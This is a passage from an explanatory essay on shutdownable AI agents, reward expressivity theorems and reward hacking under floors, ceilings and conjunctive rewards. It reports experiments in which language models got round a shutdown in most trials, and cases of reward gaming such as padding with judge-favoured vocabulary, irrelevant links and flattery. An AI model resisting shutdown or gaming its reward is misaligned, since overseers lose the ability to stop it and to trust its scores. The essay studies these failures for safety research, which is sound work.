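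*Towards shutdownable agents*, the team's online account of the project, reports that DReST lowered the share of answers that influenced shutdown in all four language models, by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on a conventional reward. On a follow-up test, where a model could expect to gain little by influencing shutdown, the share fell by 17 to 27 points. These are useful reductions on an unfamiliar task, but the smallest are modest for a method meant to remove the motive to influence shutdown altogether.

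### The price of not minding

Thorstad argues that neutrality makes agents much less productive. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 100. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference between their measure and ordinary usefulness.

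He compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he would rather keep the money whether or not he is jailed. His mistake is ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores its own influence on how long it runs.

For a tax-dodger this is clearly a mistake, but the designers want the agent to ignore that influence because it gives an ordinary agent a reason to resist shutdown. Ignoring it still reduces performance. For example, a research assistant that doesn't mind when it stops might not ask for the extra hour that an experiment needs. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how strongly agents would resist shutdown without the gap in their preferences, and on whether another method would work with less loss of performance.

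Thorstad thinks the danger may be smaller than it looks. He reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the models were asked to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

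These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, but they are less reassuring about instructions as a safeguard. Benavoli and colleagues point out that most models in Schlatter's experiment resisted more when the request was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that should take precedence, than when it came from the user. The models also date from 2025, and none had much to gain by finishing a list of maths problems. Benavoli and colleagues' alternative is to give a shutdown instruction strict priority, but this would leave an agent free to value longer runs the rest of the time.

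### What would settle the matter

No experiment will settle whether the traveller may rationally let a lost option guide her choice, but researchers could test whether gaps in a machine's preferences make it exploitable. They could present it with the two trades and the four offers, announcing them in advance only some of the time, and count how often it ends up with something worse than it could have kept. They could also give it hundreds of related choices and check whether one set of weights comes to predict them all.

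For the shutdown proposal, researchers would need to show that DReST produces a preferential gap rather than just a habit of choosing run lengths at random. As in the small-improvement test, they could add coins to the short run and see whether the agent still chooses it about as often. They could then keep training the same agent with an ordinary reward for finishing its work, to see whether it starts trading coins for time. Wentworth and Lorell's argument gives reason to think it might.

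The tests also need to look more like real work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a method for turning any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, which could let researchers test a model halfway through a long programming or research task. The most informative experiment would use such tasks to compare models trained with DReST to ordinary models given clear shutdown instructions. If the instructions kept models from interfering with shutdown just as reliably, even when a model had a lot to gain by continuing, designers would have little reason to accept the loss of performance.

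## What a single reward can and cannot express

DReST, the reward in the shutdown experiments, depends on what the agent did in earlier runs. Most reinforcement learning uses a simpler kind, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Several mathematical results since 2020 describe which goals a designer can express with a Markov reward.

Most of these results respond to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

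### When the hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories and lotteries between histories. A history is a list of steps, each consisting of what the agent observed and what it then did.

If the ordering satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and some reward represents the goal. We can set the reward at each step to the rise in utility. If the utility goes from 0 to 2 and then to 5, the rewards are 2 and 3. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward to be enough, the ordering must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

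The fifth axiom allows a step to make everything after it matter less. It doesn't allow a step to reverse which of two futures is better. Formally, let t·A mean step t followed by A, where A is a history or a lottery. For each step t, there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 that makes these two gambles equally good for every A and B:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

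If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses. Suppose t is an hour's wait, A is a good afternoon and B is a dull one. The agent then doesn't mind which afternoon the wait would delay.

A Markov reward follows in a few steps:

1. The two gambles have the same expected utility, so u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).
2. Rearranging gives u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B).
3. This is true for every A and B, so the difference depends only on t. Call it r(t).
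4. Then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). If we give the empty history a utility of 0 and apply this formula to each step in turn, the utility of a history is r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, a discounted total of Markov rewards.

Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so the five axioms are necessary as well as sufficient.

The theorem lets the discount vary between steps, whereas the usual formula has one fixed γ. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) treats a varying discount as a second signal, a "reward multiplier", and finds that a plain sum of rewards is enough only under a stronger axiom. Bowling and colleagues suggest that the designer could apply the discounts before sending the reward. The agent then receives a single number, but one that depends on earlier steps.

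### Unranked options need several rewards

Incomplete preferences violate the completeness axiom, whereas a single reward leaves no pair of policies unranked. A single reward can still agree with every ranking that a person does have. For the person who allows any weight from 0.45 to 0.55 on objective 1, a reward with a weight of 0.5 ranks A+ above A and A++ above C, as she does. But it also ranks A+ above C and ties A with C, although she has no ranking of either pair. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, would count this as success because they require a reward to match only the comparisons that a partial ordering contains, but it is a failure for a designer who wants the machine to recognise a hard choice.

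Several rewards together can preserve the gaps in her preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed that a set of utility functions represents her preferences if they satisfy the other axioms in a suitable form. Two gambles are then equally good only if they have the same expected utility under every function in the set, so the four steps above work for each function separately and produce a set of Markov rewards that share the same discounts. This construction needs the independence axiom, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* recommends giving up.

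### A robot in two rooms

Some goals rank every option, yet no Markov reward can express them. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent has two states and two actions, and must choose a different action in each state. For instance, the agent could be a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms and can turn left or right in each. Its designer accepts left in room 1 and right in room 2 (LR), or the reverse (RL), but not the same turn in both rooms (LL or RR).

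Suppose the robot's turns don't affect where it goes next. Let l₁ be the discounted total reward it earns in room 1 by always turning left there, r₁ the total for always turning right, and l₂ and r₂ the corresponding totals for room 2.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Total |
|---|---|---|
| LR | Yes | l₁ + r₂ |
| RL | Yes | r₁ + l₂ |
| LL | No | l₁ + l₂ |
| RR | No | r₁ + r₂ |

The totals for the two acceptable pairs of turns, LR and RL, add up to l₁ + r₁ + l₂ + r₂, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable pairs, LL and RR. So no choice of rewards can make both LR and RL score higher than both LL and RR. The goal violates the fifth axiom because changing the robot's turn in room 1 reverses which turn is better in room 2.

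Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction but must keep to the one it picks. A developer might likewise accept either British or American spelling from a language model, as long as the model uses the same one in every conversation. A reward that scores each response separately cannot express this requirement.

Abel and colleagues estimated how often no suitable reward exists by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. We can infer little from random sets about the goals that designers actually have. The researchers also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It needs a full description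 of the environment, and a reward that suits one environment may fail in another.

A designer who wants only one particular policy has an easier job. To get LR, she can reward left turns in room 1 and right turns in room 2. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward.

### Only weighted sums reduce to one reward

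Skalse and Abate set a higher standard, on which a reward must rank all policies correctly. Their reason is that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to guide the choice among imperfect ones. They consider goals that rank policies by their expected totals on several objectives. A single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if it is the ranking of a weighted sum. The idea of the proof is as follows:

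1. For each policy, list how many times we expect the agent to take each action in each state, counting later times for less.
2. To find a policy's expected total for any Markov reward, multiply each entry in its list by the reward for that state and action, then add the results. Every such total is a linear function of the list.
3. Suppose one reward reproduces the ranking. Two policies with the same total on every objective must then have the same total on this reward.
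4. A linear function that stays constant whenever certain other linear functions do is a weighted sum of them, plus perhaps a constant.

The technical part is showing that the available policies vary enough for step 4 to apply. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem.

Maximising the worst objective (max-min) fails this test unless the same objective is always the lowest. Suppose one policy achieves option A's scores (10, 0), another achieves option C's (0, 10), and a mixture of the two averages (5, 5). Max-min ties A with C, so the reward must give them the same total. The mixture's expected total is an average of those two, so it is also the same, but max-min ranks the mixture above both.

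A single reward cannot express a lexicographic order either, except in trivial cases. The reward needs some weight on objective 2 to break ties on objective 1. If that weight is a thousandth of the weight on objective 1, a gain of 10 on objective 2 outweighs a loss of 0.005 on objective 1, which the lexicographic order never permits. However, when there are finitely many states and actions, a small enough weight still selects the correct best policy, and only the ranking of suboptimal policies is wrong. A single reward is even less able to express max-min, because no weights make (5, 5) better than both A and C.

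Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity axiom, which allows lexicographic rewards made of two or more numbers. They show that the best policies under these rewards keep many of the convenient properties of the best policies under a single reward, but that the best policies in constrained problems do not.

### Floors can require a random policy

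A floor on an average violates the independence axiom, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. The table of four options gives another example. Suppose the goal is to maximise objective 1 with a floor of 3 on the average of objective 2. B (4, 4) is better than A, which misses the floor. Mixing each option with C in a coin toss reverses this ranking. The toss between A and C averages (5, 5), and the toss between B and C averages (2, 7). Both meet the floor, and the toss with A averages more on objective 1, so it is better.

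Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example in which the best policy has to randomise. An agent starts in either a left or a right state, and only its first action counts. On the right, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both objectives. On the left, it earns nothing if it stays, but moving right earns 1 on objective 1 and −1 on objective 2. The agent must maximise objective 1 while averaging at least 0 on objective 2. If it starts on the left 80% of the time, its options include:

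| Policy on the left | Average on objective 1 | Average on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always move | 1 | −0.6 |
| Move 25% of the time | 0.4 | 0 |

Moving 25% of the time is the best the agent can do. The best probability depends on where the agent tends to start. If it started on the left only 60% of the time, it could move two thirds of the time. By contrast, an ordinary problem with one reward always has a policy that needs no randomness and is best from every starting point.

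The Lagrangian method turns the floor into a weight in a single reward, but an agent trained on that reward may learn the wrong policy even if designers find the correct multiplier and fix it. The correct multiplier here is 1, so moving earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. The random policy therefore maximises the combined reward, but so does every other policy, including always moving, which violates the floor. The agent always moves if the multiplier is below 1 and always stays if it is above 1.

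Szepesvári's remedy is to adjust the multiplier throughout training, much faster than the policy changes. In his simulation of a tiny problem, this led to the right policy, though slowly. The more common practice of adjusting the multiplier slowly left the policy swinging between extremes. He had not seen a complete proof that the remedy works.

Some designers will not want a random policy. Szepesvári notes that a website owner who lets a die decide what each visitor sees will face questions about accountability and explanation. The amount of randomness can be small, since an agent with n floors never needs to randomise in more than n states. If designers rule out randomness entirely, the best remaining policy may be much worse, and even checking whether any non-random policy meets the floors can be computationally intractable.

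*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative result to a wider class of goals, including constrained problems and learning by imitating an expert. In general, no reward that stays fixed over time can express these goals.

### What designers can recover, and at what cost

Defenders of a single reward can reply that many of these failures come from leaving information out of the state. If the state records the robot's last turn, a reward of 1 for each turn that differs from it solves the two-room problem. If the state includes the running totals of two quantities, a single reward can also express the lower of the two totals in each run. The agent receives a reward at each step equal to the rise in the lower total, so if it earns (3, 0) and then (0, 3), its rewards are 0 and then 3.

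A reward that depends on the past gives the agent more to learn. Remembering one turn only doubles the number of states, but an agent with two actions has more than a million possible sequences of 20 actions. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute them. Designers can often use a short summary of the past instead, but they have to work out what to include. A reward based on the whole history is also harder to check, because someone could read all four numbers in a reward for the two rooms but could not read a million.

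A richer state does not help with goals about averages. Even if the reward depends on history, a coin toss between A and C scores the average of their totals, so it cannot score higher than both. A designer who wants balanced averages needs a non-linear function of the expected totals, such as their product. Skalse and Abate outline how an agent could learn to maximise a smooth function of these totals through small adjustments to its policy. If the current averages are 8 and 2, a small gain on objective 1 raises the product by 2 times the gain, and a small gain on objective 2 raises it by 8 times the gain. Training therefore uses weights of 2 and 8 for the next adjustment, then recalculates them. The agent can still learn from one number at a time, but the designer has to track every objective separately to calculate it. Because the weights change, there is no fixed reward to inspect, and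 an auditor would have to examine the function and the final averages instead.

Goals about what an agent could do raise a different problem. A designer may want a robot always to be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. According to Skalse and Abate, each environment has an ordinary reward that expresses this goal, but no single reward expresses it in every environment. To write the reward for a given environment, the designer would have to identify every state from which the robot cannot return, which defeats much of the purpose of letting the robot learn about its surroundings.

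These difficulties help explain why designers accept the limits of simple rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that much of the history of rewards is due more to their computational advantages than to what they can express. There are many alternatives, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the expressive power of 17 ways to specify an objective. Designers can also settle for a reward that only approximates their objective, but it is unclear how much they would lose, and Skalse and Abate leave the worst case as an open question.

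### Inexpressible goals and badly chosen rewards

People often confuse the claim that no single reward can represent a goal with the claim that designers choose bad rewards in practice. The robot's designer can observe every turn perfectly, and still no Markov reward expresses what she wants. The developer who rewards a coding model for passing tests could express her goal with a reward of 1 for a program that works and 0 for one that doesn't, but she can't directly measure whether a program works. Splitting the reward into several objectives would not help her if each one were as poor a proxy as the tests.

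Apart from their theorems, Abel and colleagues review some practical difficulties with reward design. Designers of a household robot would struggle to choose a numerical penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. People who reward an agent by hand also tend to respond to its whole policy, even when the agent treats the reward as a judgement of its latest action.

Training a reward model for a language model on human comparisons can introduce measurement errors, and there may also be no score that fits the comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses, in which people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two to one. This can happen even if everyone has a complete and transitive ranking, for example if a third of people rank the responses 1,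 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2.

In the usual model of comparisons, a two-to-one preference requires a score difference of about 0.69. Three such preferences in a cycle would require differences that add up to about 2.08, but the differences around a cycle must add up to 0 because it ends at the response where it started. The reward model fits these preferences best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts an even split for each pair, and more data from the same people would not improve the fit.

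## Why minimum requirements might limit reward hacking, and why they might not

A reward model can predict people's judgements well on ordinary responses and still give high scores to bad responses unlike any in its training data. When developers train a language model to raise that score, its responses usually improve at first. If they keep training, the score continues to rise while the quality of the responses levels off and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and supporters of floors and ceilings hope to keep training from reaching that point.

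### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

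They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of log(new probability ÷ old probability), and it is 0 when the policies are identical. For best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 it is about 5.9. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
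- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β the later losses. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n sampling rises to 1 at d = 2, then falls back to 0 at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, and more training data also reduced the losses. Adding a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

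Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in quality, so quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy score.

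Later work has extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounted for the amount of preference data. In its theory, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Setting K much higher than log M therefore adds risk without raising the largest achievable gain.

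On this account, more data raises the limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although log M without the square root did about as well for the smallest proxies. They selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels.

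Quality does not always rise and then fall as a model optimizes a proxy. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, paired true rewards with imperfect proxies in many small simulated environments and found that the true reward dropped in 19.3% of their experiments. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score is wrong everywhere but does no harm. Distance from the starting policy also doesn't reliably predict danger, because an exploit may be close to what the model already does.

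Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically, and a small example illustrates this. An agent has 10 hours to divide between checking facts and polishing prose. An hour of checking adds 2 to the true value and an hour of polishing adds 1, but the proxy counts checking as 1 and polishing as 2. While the agent has unused hours, working longer raises both the proxy and the true value. Once it has used all 10, it can raise the proxy only by moving hours from checking to polishing. Each hour moved adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 from the true value.

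### What happens to the objectives left out

The proxy in that example gives some credit for checking facts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that omit some objectives entirely. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a machine maximises a function of only some of them. They prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could give up a little of that attribute to gain on one that the function includes.

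Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible result is 5 on each, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is very hard to measure. Suppose also that no score can fall below 0. The table shows where the system ends up with and without minimum requirements for diversity and well-being.

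| Floors | Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 each | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity at least 4 | 6.5 each | 4 | 0 | 17.0 |
| Diversity and well-being at least 4 | 5.8 each | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |

Two floors recover nearly all of the loss, even though neither is at the ideal level. But in the second row, where there is a floor on diversity and no floor on well-being, well-being still falls to 0.

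Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and extreme trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile, for instance because each further gain matters less. They also show that a machine that keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level can only do good, provided that the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly. If the designers also keep changing which attributes the machine may trade off, it eventually reaches the best possible state. Both remedies require a way to protect attributes that the designers may have left out because they could not measure them.

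### Paying only when everything holds

Minimum requirements can apply to averages, as in a constrained decision process, or to each response, as in a conjunctive reward, which is 1 when a response meets every criterion in a group and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a language model's answers should be accurate, clear and properly sourced, and they meet these criteria independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the developer gives a third of a point for each criterion met, the expected reward is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 3, or about 0.667. Raising any of the three probabilities by 0.1 adds about 0.033. The model therefore gains as much from improving its already clear prose as from an equal improvement in its poor sourcing, and the prose may be easier to improve.

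With a conjunctive reward, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. Raising the probability of good sourcing by 0.1 adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. This is 4.5 times the gain from raising accuracy or clarity by the same amount, which adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018. In general, improving one criterion raises the expected reward by the size of the improvement times the product of the other probabilities, so the same improvement adds most on the criterion the model meets least often.

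A conjunctive reward also limits how far high scores on some criteria can make up for a low score on another. Suppose training could make the model perfectly accurate and clear while its sourcing fell from 0.2 to 0.05. The sum would rise from 0.667 to 0.683, so training on it would favour the change, whereas the conjunctive reward would fall from 0.162 to 0.05.

Minimum requirements on averages are weaker than minimum requirements on each answer. If half of a model's answers are accurate but not well sourced, and the other half are well sourced but not accurate, the model meets a minimum average of 0.5 for both accuracy and sourcing. Its conjunctive reward is still 0, because no answer is both accurate and well sourced.

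Minimum requirements can also make successes too rare to learn from. Many training methods sample a group of responses to the same request and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If a response meets every criterion once in 100 attempts, a group of eight has about a 92% chance (0.99⁸) of containing no success, and a group of 64 still has about a 53% chance. When a group contains no success, every response scores 0 and the model learns nothing from them, even if some were much better than others. Adding up the scores on each criterion would have given partial credit.

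Longer lists make this worse. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 90% of the time meets all of them only 12% of the time, if the criteria are independent. Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If each of ten checks wrongly fails a good response 5% of the time, a flawless response passes all ten only 60% of the time. If meeting one criterion makes failing another more likely, the success rate is lower than the product of the probabilities.

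### Stopping at good enough

A ceiling gives no extra reward for raising an objective past a set level. In the best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, if the proxy score equals d, the gold score peaks at a proxy score of 2, so a ceiling of 2 removes the incentive to go further. The ceiling doesn't have to be exact. A ceiling of 1 or 3 still leaves a gold score of 0.75, whereas training to a proxy score of 4 would erase the gain. But the proxy score rises smoothly past the peak, so the designer needs an independent measure of quality to locate the peak even roughly.

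Stopping training early has a similar effect, and Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop. The advantage of separate ceilings is that a developer could stop rewarding one objective, such as length, at 300 words and keep rewarding others, such as accuracy. A KL penalty or early stopping restrains both at once.

A ceiling does not control how the model reaches the permitted score. If flattery is the easiest way to reach a proxy score of 2, the model has as much reason to flatter up to that point as it would without a ceiling.

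### When a few errors are enormous

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against over-optimisation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it works depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. They write the proxy score as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

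Suppose the probability that the starting model's response has an error above t is 1/t². A new policy could behave like the old one except that it produces such responses with probability 10/t:

1. Those responses each add more than t to the proxy score and occur with probability 10/t, so the average proxy score rises by roughly 10 or more.
2. If t is 1,000, the policy changes about 1% of its responses, and its KL divergence is about 0.08.
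3. If t is a million, it changes about one response in 100,000, and its KL divergence is about 0.00015.

The policy can keep the same gain while its KL divergence shrinks towards 0 by going further into the tail. Almost all its responses are unchanged, so true quality may be no better than at the start. If the errors follow a bell curve, the same method with t = 1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5,000, because the starting model almost never makes errors that large.

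Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. They found that scores from two open reward models, with up to 7 billion parameters, were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. They warn, however, that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, and that future rewards may have heavier tails.

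The theorem shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A bounded reward rules them out, which is an argument for ceilings, but the ceiling has to apply to each response. If each response can score at most 5, a policy that produces an extreme response once in 100,000 gains almost nothing from it. A ceiling on the average score doesn't prevent the problem, because a few extreme responses can raise the average to the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors and a KL penalty, a limit on the average even favours policies that rely on rare extreme responses, since they can collect nearly all the available reward while barely differing from the starting policy.

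### Requirements that can be gamed

A model can learn to satisfy the measurement used for a floor or criterion without meeting the underlying requirement. Suppose the check for good sourcing only counts links, so the model can pass it every time with irrelevant ones. Doing so raises the expected reward from 0.667 to 0.933 under the sum, and from 0.162 to 0.81, a fivefold increase, under the conjunctive reward. The conjunctive reward therefore directs training towards the hardest criterion, but also towards cheating on that criterion if cheating is easier than meeting it.

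Wahi describes a production system that identified defects and explained them. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by adding vocabulary the judge favored. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change, so requiring it to stay at or above its old level would not have prevented the inflated approval rate. A minimum requirement can stop a system from sacrificing one objective to raise another, but it can't stop a score from rising without real improvement when no other objective falls.

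Using several measures of the same requirement helps if they fail on different responses. Suppose three graders each wrongly approve 10% of bad responses. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve only 1 in 1,000 bad responses. If they have the same blind spots, all three approve 1 in 10, and the second and third graders add nothing. Reward models trained on the same data or from the same starting model are likely to share blind spots. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that combining reward models can reduce over-optimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues. Its title says that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

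### Whether any proxy is safe

If a designer could find a proxy that never conflicted with the true reward, she would not need minimum requirements to prevent reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy "unhackable" if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must clean each room completely or not at all. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

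Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that only cleans the attic, and does so half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that only cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical:

1. As with the Markov rewards discussed earlier, a policy's total on any reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state.
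2. Unless two such functions rank all policies alike, or one of them is constant, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other.
3. So if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank the policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score.

Considering only policies that score near the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because that set still includes such variations. A minimum requirement on an expected total usually doesn't help either, because a policy that exceeds the minimum still exceeds it after a small enough change. The two rewards can therefore still rank policies differently even when those policies meet every requirement. The theorem also applies to a conjunctive reward, since that is itself a reward.

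A finite list of policies can have useful unhackable proxies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this part of the result by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the available policies, limit optimisation, or use something other than reward maximisation, such as constrained reinforcement learning.

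Their definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. It treats a tiny disagreement the same as a disaster. It also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change but would have scored lower on clean dishes. An agent will not necessarily hack a hackable proxy.

### Proxies that are right most of the time

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what designers worry about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one above. It starts from a reference policy, such as the model before training, and considers proxies that have correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

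Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent against the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. This resembles maximising the worst objective, with possible true rewards in place of objectives. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the gain in the proxy, and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is calculated by taking the ratio of how often the two policies take each action in each state, subtracting 1, squaring the result, and averaging over the reference policy's behaviour.

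Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with P = 1 and χ² = 2 is certain to gain at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. A policy that moves further, with P = 1.5 and χ² = 6.25, has a guaranteed gain of 1.2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. The second policy scores higher on the proxy but may be no better than the reference policy. A designer can use the bound to decide when to stop without first seeing quality fall.

The choice of distance also matters. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² stays at about 100 however far the policy goes into the tail, while the KL divergence shrinks towards 0. The guarantee assumes the rewards have finite variance, so it doesn't cover this example, but a χ² penalty would at least penalize the change.

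Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than an earlier method in five simulated environments. Their guarantee does not cover policies that do anything the reference policy never does, because a correlation gives no information about unobserved behaviour. Capable agents may find their exploits in such behaviour. A minimum requirement could help there, but only if its designer had anticipated the kind of harm and its measure still worked on unfamiliar behaviour.

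### Predictions

Researchers can test these arguments by training the same model on the same criteria with different rewards. They need a measure of quality that isn't used in training, because a model trained on any reward will look successful when scored by that reward.

| Change to the reward | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only when all criteria hold, instead of adding them | The criterion that the model meets least often improves most | Gains spread as they do under the sum |
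| The same change, when successes are very rare | Learning slows or stops, and easier tasks or larger groups restore it | Learning is just as fast as under the sum |
| Put a ceiling on a proxy near its turning point | Independent quality stays near its peak as training continues | Quality falls anyway, or peaks just as high and lasts as long without a ceiling |
| Add floors for some objectives | Objectives without floors decline as much as before, or more | Unnamed objectives improve too |
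| Add a second measure of a requirement | Hacking falls much more if the two measures make different mistakes | A near-copy of the first measure works as well |
| Include a hard criterion that is easy to fake | A conjunctive reward produces more faking than a sum | Faking is equally common under both |

The fourth prediction could fail, encouragingly, if a model that learns to source its claims properly also becomes more careful about things nobody asked for. The listed requirements would then protect some unlisted objectives too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical model rules this out by assuming that objectives compete for limited resources, so researchers would have to test for it by measuring some objectives that they deliberately left off the list.

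## Experiments with constrained and reweighted rewards

Several research groups have trained language models with floors, ceilings or pass-or-fail requirements, and some of these models resisted reward hacking far better than models trained on a plain sum of rewards. It is hard to tell whether the constraints were the reason. A constrained method may stop rewarding an objective once it reaches a set level, but it often also changes the weights during training or adds a new measure of quality, and either change could reduce reward hacking without any constraint.

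### Targets for a small chatbot

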